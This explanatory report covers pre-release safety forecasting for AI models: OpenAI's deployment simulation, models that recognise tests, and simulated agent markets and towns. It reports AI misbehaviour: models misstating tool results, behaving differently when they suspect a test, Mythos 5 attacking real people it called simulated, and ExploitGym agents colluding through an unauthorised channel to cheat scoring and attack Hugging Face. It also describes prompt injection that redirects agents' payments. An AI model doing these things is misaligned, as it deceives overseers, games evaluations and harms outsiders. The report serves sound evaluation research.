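Under the European rules, a manufacturer has to report every year on whether its automated vehicles perform as the pre-sale assessment predicted. OpenAI has made a similar comparison for AI models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method for estimating, before a new model is released, how often it will misbehave in ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the details and compares the estimates with what happened after release.

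### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI starts with a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, and removes identifying information. In each conversation, it deletes the old model's reply to one of the user's messages, along with everything after it, and has the new model reply instead.

A separate AI model, the grader, checks each new reply for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or reinforcing a user's delusions. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After the release, OpenAI applies the same grader to the new model's real replies and compares the two rates. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026.

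Waymo also replays recordings with new software in control, but it has to assume how other road users would have reacted. OpenAI avoids that problem by stopping after one reply, so it doesn't have to simulate the user.

One of the 20 behaviours is "lying about tools", which covers misstating what a tool such as web search returned, or inventing a result. GPT-5.2 did this in 65.0 of every 100,000 real replies. When GPT-5.4 answered the GPT-5.2 conversations in simulation, the grader flagged 198.2 per 100,000, so the forecast was that the behaviour would roughly triple. The real rate after release was 206.8. Williams and colleagues measure the error as a ratio, with the larger rate on top:

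$$\frac{206.8}{198.2} \approx 1.04.$$

A forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of 3.2. The simulation used roughly 200,000 conversations, so the grader must have flagged about 400 replies. Chance alone could move a count of that size by 10% either way, so the simulation's forecast could hardly have been closer except by luck.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. GPT-5.2 did this 11.0 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a fall to 1.7, but the real rate rose to 35.2, which is 21 times the forecast.

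To find the cause of such errors, the team ran the released GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, much as engineers compare a recorded landing with a simulation of it. The model and the conversations were the same, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. The team suspects the main problem was that it generated the simulated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and it has since corrected this. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

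### How the forecasts compare with simpler ones

The forecasts were off by a median factor of about 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from a rare one, though OpenAI acknowledges that the worst errors are roughly ten times larger.

Williams and colleagues also found that when the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's *challenging prompts*, a set of real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted it correctly in 7 of 13 (54%).

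That gap is less reliable than it looks, because three of the five cases in which only the simulation was right concerned support for extremism. No model had failed the challenging prompts on extremism, so those prompts gave a tie, which the team counted as a wrong answer. In the same three cases, the simulated rates of flagged replies differed by only about one in 200,000 between the old model and the new one. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7.

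As with other relative claims, the direction of a change is easier to predict than the rate itself. For hateful content, the simulation predicted a rate of 25.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, well below the real 39.0. But it also underestimated the rate for GPT-5.2, so it predicted a 1.8-fold increase when the real increase was 2.2-fold.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better overall on the team's main statistical measure. Among the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer for 8. Developers most need to know about these large changes, but they can't tell beforehand which behaviours will change that much, and a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on them.

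OpenAI registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. It registered the published forecasts on 20 April, after releasing the model and then improving the simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. With the March forecasts, the simulation's advantage over the challenging prompts was small enough to be due to chance.

### Rare behaviour, long conversations and outside checks

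OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million, but it would happen about 100 times a month on a service with a billion monthly conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling, as engineers do with encounter models.

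Because the simulation stops after one reply, it can't show how a user would respond to the new model, or what the model would do twenty messages later. Early experiments with several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates, but the grader in the main study labels only the final reply, so it isn't designed to find harm that builds up gradually. The simulation also reuses conversations with the old model, and people may ask a more capable one for different things.

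The comparison with real use can't reveal errors in the grader, because OpenAI uses the same grader before and after release. If the grader misses half of all lies about tools, both measured rates will be half the true ones and can still match. For some behaviours, the grader also relies on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, and future models may write less of it or conceal their intentions.

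Outsiders can't repeat the study because OpenAI's conversations are private, so the team also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders could therefore use public data for a rough independent check, but they would still depend on OpenAI to reveal whether their forecasts came true.

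### Simulating the tools as well

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chat. A single task can involve hundreds of steps in which the agent reads files, changes them or contacts other computers. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another AI model to simulate the system's response to each step.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulating model a record of the original task, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. An AI judge saw a real and a simulated version of the same task and had to pick the real one. Without the extra material, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all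 of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give.

The team had repeatedly adjusted the simulator to fool this kind of judge, so another model might still detect a difference. A convincing response can also be wrong, for example about whether a file exists. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in simulation, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality, which is more reassuring. OpenAI later included forecasts for both ChatGPT and internal traffic in GPT-5.6's system card, the safety report that accompanies the model.

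### Models that can tell a test from real use

A collision avoidance algorithm calculates the same advisory from the same inputs, whether they come from a radar or a simulator. An AI model, however, may detect signs of a test in its inputs and behave differently. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

Researchers have two main ways to measure whether a model recognises a test. They can search the model's chain of thought for remarks about a test, but this misses any recognition that doesn't appear there. They can also show the model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test, but this may reveal an ability that the model wouldn't use unprompted.

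With the second method, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It classified nearly all of OpenAI's traditional tests as tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Deployment Simulation therefore removes most of the clues, at least in chat.

In that comparison, however, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, whereas in a forecast the new model continues an older model's. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that how much a conversation seems like a test depends partly on which model wrote it, and that replacing even the last nine messages doesn't remove the effect. The problem is probably smaller for OpenAI, which replaces one GPT model with another, than it would be between models from different companies.

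Li and colleagues worked with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors.

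AISI has tried to make its own simulations harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI company in which the model worked as a research assistant. On ordinary coding tasks, no model could tell the simulation from real use more than 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But tasks that offered a chance to sabotage safety research still seemed more test-like to the models than real work did. That may be unavoidable, because few real users give a model such tasks.

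Some models suspected a test unprompted much more often than others. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 26.5% of cases without a chain of thought and 36.3% with one, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any model, but they acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

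More realistic tests can also produce different results. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the simulator drafted several versions of each step, and a copy of the tested model chose the most realistic. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared two transcripts, it wrongly picked the test as the more realistic one 26% of the time, up from 10%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share rose only from 2% to 7%.

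In the more realistic tests, Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5 behaved better, mainly because the tests no longer created the crises that had led it to take drastic action. Some of these changes in behaviour therefore came from the different situations rather than from less suspicion of being tested.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) used a simpler remedy when testing models that control a simulated robot. The models often suspected a test if a hazard appeared immediately, so Alt gave them one or two harmless chores first.

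### Why the error can go either way

A model that recognises a test may behave well because it expects someone to check its work. It may also behave badly because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it takes to be real, and that it suspects a simulation in 60% of test runs. If $x$ is its rate of misbehaviour in those suspicious runs, the test will measure

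$$0.6\,x + 0.4 \times 10\%.$$

| Effect of the suspicion | Misbehaviour in suspicious runs | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves better because it expects a check | 2% | 5.2% |
| No effect | 10% | 10% |
| The model behaves worse because nothing seems real | 30% | 22% |

The same model could therefore appear half as dangerous as it is in real use, or more than twice as dangerous. Running more tests wouldn't correct the error. Leaving out the runs in which the model suspects a test wouldn't fully correct it either, because the model may not write its suspicion down, and the runs that arouse suspicion may be those with the strongest temptation to misbehave.

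*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves that an average score alone can't reveal such a gap. A model that always misbehaves in test-like situations and never in realistic ones has the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. In another example from the paper, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and 25% of the time in use, so it meets a 10% limit only during testing.

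Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experimental evidence of this effect from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when they added such reasoning.

### Mythos 5 and the real people it called simulated

In July 2026, AISI discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test, whom it described in its reasoning as simulated.

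In November, AISI published a study of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recreated the situation without internet access and gave the model more and more information showing that its target was a real person. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run, even with the most information. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. A written instruction not to attack stopped it in most runs, but not all.

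The researchers then placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Six models tried to attack outsiders at least sometimes, Mythos 5 most often. Most of the models considered, in more than half of their runs, whether the internet services they used were simulated. In this study, *simulation awareness* means noticing that the surroundings aren't real, and *evaluation awareness* means recognising that the purpose is to test the model's conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues expect simulation awareness to make a model look worse than it is, and evaluation awareness to make it look better.

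OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its attacks may be weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. The researchers left the model out of their main analysis of the recreated incident for this reason. Anthropic's newer models attacked rarely or never, but they suspected a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5 did. The study doesn't establish whether they are better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

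The results for Mythos 5 itself are easier to interpret. It said in only 2% of runs that its conduct might be under test, but when the researchers asked afterwards about the purpose, it identified such a test in 45% of cases. It sometimes called its surroundings simulated, but it had done the same in July, when the people were real. Its reasons were also poor; for example, it took a person's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the person was fake. A developer therefore can't dismiss an attack in simulation just because the model called the target simulated.

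Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model mentions a simulation. They point out that OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its real internal traffic. But that rate is far below Astra's 89%, so a simulation could exaggerate how often Astra misbehaves in ordinary work. A real cybersecurity exercise may be closer to the simulation, because such exercises are often partly artificial.

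A difference in test awareness could also distort a comparison in OpenAI's system card for Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's exercises, Sol called its tool results fabricated in only 24% of runs. OpenAI's simulator uses much more material from real tasks, so the gap in awareness may be smaller there. OpenAI could check for distortion by comparing the simulation's forecast with both models' real Codex traffic.

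## Simulated populations of AI agents compared with real ones

OpenAI can check its forecasts against real user traffic because each forecast concerns a single model working for a single person. Other problems arise from interactions between agents. In an early free-flight design, for example, manoeuvres created almost as many conflicts as they solved. Researchers have therefore begun to simulate markets and societies of many AI agents. They can run the actual AI models in these simulations, whereas aviation researchers had to approximate their pilots. But researchers simulating AI agents have to invent almost everything around them, including the customers, the prices and the consequences of a bad decision.

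### A market with AI buyers and sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market that Microsoft built to study AI agents that buy from and sell to one another. The larger version has 100 customers, each with an AI assistant, and 300 businesses, each with an AI agent. An assistant searches a catalogue, exchanges messages with businesses, receives offers and pays for one. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in some experiments and contractors in others, and all the data are artificial.

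Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that lacks any of them is worthless to that customer. The gain from a purchase is

$$U = V \times F - P,$$

where $P$ is the price, $V$ is twice the average price of the items, and $F$ is 1 if the purchase includes everything and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a meal costs $10 on average. A customer who buys it for $9 at a restaurant with outdoor seating gains $11, while one who pays $7 at a restaurant without it loses $7. The assistant therefore has to ask about the seating before it compares prices. Adding up all the customers' gains gives the market's consumer welfare.

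The team tested nine models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba. The best came close to the highest possible welfare when given the three businesses that matched best. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results lowered welfare further. When the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, welfare fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 4% with GPT-4o.

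In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred, but its customers' welfare still fell by about a fifth, according to Microsoft's own summary.

### Fake awards and hidden instructions

Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards or made up satisfied customers, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most aggressive businesses used *prompt injection*, which is text made to look like an instruction that the assistant must obey.

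With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4b, prompt injection redirected all payments to the cheating business. The two open models also paid more to businesses with fake awards or reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all the manipulation attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable mainly to the strongest injections.

A successful attack in this market probably exposes a real weakness, because the same model and the same malicious text could be used in reality. A failed attack is weaker evidence of safety, because the cheating businesses used fixed texts, whereas a real fraudster would keep trying new ones until one worked.

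### Taking the first offer

The assistants also strongly preferred whichever offer arrived first. Microsoft's summary gives these figures for five of the models.

| Model | Chose first offer | Chose second | Chose third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4b | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

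GPT-4.1 picked the first business to respond 60% of the time when choosing a contractor, the lowest share that Bansal and colleagues report for any model. They conclude that responding first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so businesses would gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell.

All these percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each row represents 15 purchases. The preference for first offers is still clear, because an assistant choosing at random among three offers would have only about a 3% chance of taking the first at least 9 times out of 15. The size of the advantage is much less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently took 14 first offers and one third offer, a ratio of 14. With one more third offer and one fewer first offer, the ratio would have been 6.5.

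It's also unclear how much worse off customers would be if agents took the first offer. In a related test of search order, the three businesses were identical. If the offers in this test were identical too, taking the first one left the customer no worse off. Bansal and colleagues argue that even a better offer would lose if it came late. That is plausible, but a test with identical offers can't show it.

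The market was also static, so neither the agents nor the businesses learned from earlier purchases. The operator of a real marketplace who noticed the problem could collect offers for a minute and show them all together. When the study appeared in October 2025, shopping agents mostly dealt with websites designed for people, so Microsoft had no comparable real market to check its results against.

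### Agents that keep trading at a loss

Other researchers use simulated populations to test rules. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) simulates groups of 5 to 10 agents, mostly simple scripts with labels such as "honest", "opportunistic" and "deceptive". Each interaction between two agents has an estimated probability $p$ of being beneficial. The paper tests taxes, audits, suspensions and charges for harm.

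Charging agents for the harm they caused reduced the group's total welfare from +262 to −67 and left the average harmfulness of their interactions unchanged. The paper's baseline settings partly explain why. An interaction with $p = 0.6$ earns each agent 0.4 units, before any effect of reputation, but its expected harm to others is 0.8 units, so an agent that has to pay for all of it makes a net loss of 0.4 units.

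The scripted agents kept making such deals, though a sensible trader would have stopped. Aiersilan and Savitt found a better balance between welfare and harm when agents could change which interactions they accepted. The collapse is weak evidence against charging real agents for harm, because it depends on agents ignoring the charge.

### Fifteen days in five artificial towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer simulation. It ran for 15 days in five artificial towns, each with ten AI agents, more than 120 tools, and live news and weather. The agents could work, send messages, keep diaries, steal, start fires and vote on new rules. An agent died if it ran out of energy or the others voted to remove it. The towns had the same rules and roles, and differed only in the AI models behind the agents.

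| Model behind the agents | Alive after 15 days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | No crimes; 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Crimes kept rising throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | Violence and arson; all dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Few crimes, but no votes and little cooperation |
| Mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | Crimes rose quickly, then levelled off |

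The crime count covers only punches, thefts and arson. The team also checked the agents' statements against the town's accounts and found the most confirmed lies in the Claude town. In 18 cases, an agent with credits left told others that it had none and asked for some. A different measure of safety would therefore change which town looks safest.

Measuring dishonesty was also difficult. An AI classifier flagged 28 possible deceptions in the mixed town, but the team could confirm only 12. In some of the other cases, the classifier had mistaken truthful reports of thefts and fires for lies.

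Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its neighbours. The best evidence comes from the Grok agents, whose crimes fell from 4.6% of actions in the all-Grok town to 0.4% in the mixed one. The evidence that well-behaved agents become worse is much weaker, because the Claude agents went from no crimes to only three in 8,168 actions, and one agent committed all three.

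Agents running the same model could also behave very differently in the same town. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 of its 237 crimes, while the third committed 3. With so few agents, one or two of them can determine a model's average.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and saw the same broad outcomes, but their detailed figures come from one representative run of each. They make no statistical claims about which model is better, and they present their observations as illustrations, not as proof of what caused the differences. They used cheaper models instead of each company's best, and did not vary the number of agents or their roles.

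They suggest that the first week could be enough to predict how a town will end up, because the towns had already diverged by then. That would give useful warning, but they noticed the pattern only after seeing the outcomes. A fair test would run new towns for a week, record a prediction for each, and then let the towns continue.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Nobody has a real town of this kind to compare with the artificial ones, but researchers can directly check one part of such simulations. Developers often test customer service agents with another AI model playing the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) changed only the model that played the customer, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. The tasks came from τ-Bench, a widely used benchmark in which the agent handles requests such as returning an order.

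| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The same agent therefore scored 9 percentage points higher with one simulated customer than with another. Seshadri and colleagues ran the benchmark only three times with each customer, so the 95% range for that difference is wide, roughly 1 to 17 points. Even so, a developer who changed the agent and the simulated customer together could easily credit the agent with a gain that came from an easier customer.

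The team then replaced the simulated customer with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It chose 18 tasks, three at each of six success rates the agent had achieved with simulated customers (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%), so the average simulated success rate was 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which looks fairly close.

But large errors on individual tasks partly cancelled out. On the tasks that the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On the tasks with a 60% simulated success rate, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The average absolute difference between the simulated and real rates was 15.1 points.

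Some of the error on the hardest tasks may come from how the team chose them. An agent with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks may have been put in the 0% group because of bad luck. Luck explains the drop from 60% to 39% less convincingly, because rerunning those tasks should on average bring them closer to the benchmark's overall rate of 68%. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that later audits found faults in some of the benchmark's tasks and scoring. However, people and simulated customers faced the same tasks.

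The simulated customers represented speakers of Standard American English better than speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), with average errors of 11.7 and 20.3 points respectively. The agent also succeeded less often with AAVE speakers, at 39.4% compared with 50.6%.

The reasons for failure differed too. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of those with simulated customers, but only 24% of those with people. The human customers more often misunderstood something or left part of the task undone. A developer who tested only in simulation might therefore focus on fixing the agent's mistakes when helping confused customers would do more good.

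A simulated customer can also spoil a test by revealing information too early, inventing facts or ending the conversation too soon. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores simulated customers for these faults separately from the agent. That makes faulty tests easier to spot, but a simulated customer that follows its instructions perfectly may still behave unlike a person.

Seshadri and colleagues tested one agent in one kind of shop, with people who were following written instructions rather than returning their own goods. Each conversation had only one agent and one customer, so the study doesn't measure how errors spread through a population. Errors could build up quickly. If each message had a 5% chance of making a conversation depart from what real participants would do, about 40% of ten-message conversations would depart from it.

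### A light that was still on

The physical world can also respond differently from a simulation. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed simulated smart-home tests in a real home. In a typical test, a command switches off a lamp and the test checks the result a fraction of a second later. A camera monitored the real lamp, after a check confirmed that it could distinguish on from off.

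All 240 lamp tests with fixed commands passed in the simulator. In 42 of them, the camera showed the real lamp in the wrong state when checked, though every lamp reached the right state soon afterwards. When a live AI agent chose the commands, the camera's results differed from the simulator's in 12 of 32 tests.

A short delay hardly matters for a lamp, but an agent that checks a heater too early could wrongly conclude that it is off. The share of failures also depends on the delays tested. Zhan and colleagues deliberately included checks after as little as 0.05 seconds, so 42 in 240 isn't an estimate of how often smart homes fail in everyday use.

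The team then tried to predict which passes would mislead. If $n$ earlier tests of one type had passed and $k$ of those had failed in the real home, it estimated the risk as

$$\hat r = \frac{k + \tfrac12}{n + 1}.$$

With 3 failures in 10 passes, the estimated risk is 32%. The team fixed its estimates in advance, then applied them to a new arrangement in which a door sensor controlled a lamp. The passes for this arrangement came from the home's real software connected to virtual devices, not from the original simulator.

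The table gives the *Brier score* of four forecasting methods. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of failure and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast based on | First 3 sessions | Next 8 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the earlier pass | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Average risk for the arrangement and delay | 0.16 | 0.20 |
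| SimVerity's estimates | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Each device's measured delays | 0.16 | 0.03 |

SimVerity beat the average-risk forecast in all 11 sessions. But a simple table of each device's delays beat SimVerity in 7 of the last 8 sessions, when curtains controlled the lighting. SimVerity's more general method may be useful when conditions change, but three sessions in natural light are too few to establish that.

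Zhan and colleagues also ran a second simulator on some of the tests. It agreed with the first wherever both produced a result, including 21 of 120 cases in which the camera contradicted them both. Two simulators can make the same error, so their agreement could not replace observing the lamp itself.

The predictions come from one home, and no test involved a population of agents. Engineers can measure a lamp's delay beforehand because it stays much the same whatever other agents are doing, but an agent in a market may change its behaviour because the other agents have changed theirs.

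### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of real agents worked together during a test that was supposed to keep them apart. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in separate *sandboxes* (closed-off computing environments). The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days.

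The agents found a way to communicate through a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood contractor, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents developed a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying together to make the test's scoring system accept the cheating. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports METR's figures of more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents that took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models.

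OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, so the test wasn't designed to measure cooperation. Running one properly isolated agent 1,200 times would have produced plenty of data on individual skill but none on what the agents would do together.

The test also harmed a company that had nothing to do with it. Fraud in Microsoft's artificial market costs nobody any money, but these agents reached real computers. Researchers who connect a simulated population to the internet to make it more realistic therefore need to protect people outside the experiment.

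### Comparing a forecast with a real population

Neither Bansal et al. nor Akkil et al. compared their simulated populations with real ones. OpenAI and Zhan et al. did check forecasts against reality, but only forecasts about individual models or devices.

A company that runs a market for AI agents could make the missing comparison between simulated and real agents for common behaviour. Before opening the market, it could use a simulation to predict how often assistants will take the first offer, publish the prediction, and then check it against real purchases. If the simulation predicted 90% and the real share was 50%, a few hundred purchases by independently run assistants would be more than enough to reveal the error.

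Rare collective events would be much harder to check. The 700 agents that joined the July attack were influencing one another, so they count as one event, not 700. By the clean-record formula, it would take about 300 separate populations without such an event to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one population in 100 would do something similar. Running them one after another for 15 days each, as long as the artificial towns ran, would take about 12 years. Researchers could save time by running simulated populations side by side, but they would still need real ones to check whether the simulated rate was right.

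## The conditions that made simulation evidence acceptable, applied to AI agent ecosystems

Nobody can run 300 real populations of AI agents to learn how often one organises an attack. Aviation authorities accepted simulated landings because they, too, couldn't ask for 3 million real test landings. The table compares the main aviation and driving cases and identifies the weakest point of the evidence in each.

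| Case | What simulation supported | Weakest point | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing | Approval against a limit of about one bad landing in a million | Test flights may not meet the strongest permitted winds | Authorities accept four landings at 80% of the wind limit if the system still has margin |
| Antenna covers on airliners | Approval of small changes without new flight tests | Engineers can't yet reliably estimate a model's error outside tested conditions | EASA decides case by case how far to extend the method |
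| Boeing 737 MAX | A "major" rating for unwanted MCAS activation | The trials left out the warnings that a faulty sensor sets off | Two crashes killed 346 people, and Boeing redesigned the software |
| TCAS 7.1 and ACAS Xa | The TCAS upgrade and a proposal to allow ACAS Xa | Most runs used perfect sensors and standard pilots | Runs with random altimeter errors cut ACAS Xa's advantage from 19% to 10% in one set of encounters |
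| Parallel approaches at Denver | Approval of three simultaneous streams | Nobody had counted real blunders | A 2010 investigation found a twelfth of the programme's assumed rate |
| Self-separating aircraft | Comparison of designs, with no approval | Nobody had compared the simulated crews with independent data | The researchers called for more validation |
| Waymo | The company's own decisions to launch | Waymo owns the car, the simulator and the benchmark | Its cars passed stopped school buses, a fault the collision tests weren't designed to find |
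| EU rules for driverless vehicles | Approval beyond the required physical tests | A simulator's credibility has no general pass mark | Two authorities could judge the same simulator differently |

Eight conditions account for most of the difference between the stronger and weaker cases.

1. A bounded operating domain. Automatic landing follows a fixed path within stated wind limits, so engineers know what to simulate.
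2. Event frequencies taken from records. Encounter models use millions of hours of radar data, whereas the parallel approach programme guessed its blunder rate.
3. Parts that engineers can validate separately. They can measure an aeroplane's aerodynamics, landing gear and radio beams one at a time.
4. A fixed system version. After a software update, old test miles count in full only if the new version is certain to be no worse.
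5. A system that doesn't react to being tested. A collision avoidance algorithm treats simulated and real inputs alike, but Denver's controllers knew that another blunder was coming.
6. An acceptance criterion set beforehand. The touchdown limits are fixed numbers, while EUROCONTROL had to judge which losses of safety were serious.
7. Reviewers with access to the models. Two outside organisations checked EUROCONTROL's encounters, but outsiders can't run Waymo's car through its test situations.
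8. Reporting in service that corrects the models. Recorded alerts gave researchers realistic pilot delays, whereas the FAA's order to collect blunder data produced none.

Automatic landing comes closest to meeting all eight conditions. The MAX trials were weak on several, because the response times didn't come from records of airline pilots, the missing warnings came from interactions between parts, and the test pilots knew which fault to expect. But Denver won approval with a guessed blunder rate, so a missing condition weakens the evidence but doesn't always prevent acceptance.

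### Which conditions rules could create

Whether agent ecosystems can meet these conditions depends largely on who governs them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems run by one organisation from two kinds of wider system. Under *federated governance*, agents from several organisations follow shared rules, which a marketplace operator might set. In *open environments*, such as the open web, there is no central authority.

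The table shows the verdict for one example of each broader kind. A condition "fails for now" if better methods or records could make it hold, and "fails in principle" if it can't hold unless the ecosystem itself changes.

| Condition | Marketplace with one operator | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded domain | Rules can create it | Fails in principle |
| Frequencies from records | Fails for now, until the market has logs | Fails for now |
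| Parts validated separately | Fails in principle as the only evidence | Fails in principle as the only evidence |
| Fixed version | Rules can create it | Fails in principle |
| No reaction to testing | Fails for now | Fails in principle for hostile agents |
| Criterion set beforehand | Rules can create it | Rules can create it for each developer's own agents |
| Reviewer access | Rules can create it | Rules could reach some developers |
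| Reporting in service | Rules can create it | Fails for now |

An agent's operating domain consists mainly of permissions. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an "operational envelope" that lists what a company's agent may do, which subjects it may deal with, which rules it must follow and how independently it may act. An agent that looks for money laundering, for example, may flag a payment but not approve a loan. A certificate ties the test results to one version of the agent. In the paper's pilot study, tests written from a formal description of the regulations covered only 48.3% of the requirements, so defining the envelope clearly doesn't guarantee complete testing inside it.

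Someone also has to enforce the boundary. Reid and colleagues describe a security demonstration in which hidden instructions made an agent open a new chat channel to an attacker. A marketplace operator can block this by allowing connections only to approved services, but nobody could impose that limit on the whole web and still keep it open.

Keeping the tested version fixed takes more than freezing the AI model. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue that a test result belongs to a particular combination of model, surrounding software, environment and the person or institution giving the task. New tools can change an agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same, and so can its memory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns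 that an agent that retains information may drift away from the state that evaluators approved. An operator would therefore have to register the whole configuration, and either clear the agent's memory regularly or restore it to a tested state.

The population needs a fixed version too. If 50 companies each update their agent once a month on different days, about 25 updates will occur during a 15-day test. The operator could require all updates on the same day each month, with an exception for urgent security repairs. Each exception would need at least a short retest.

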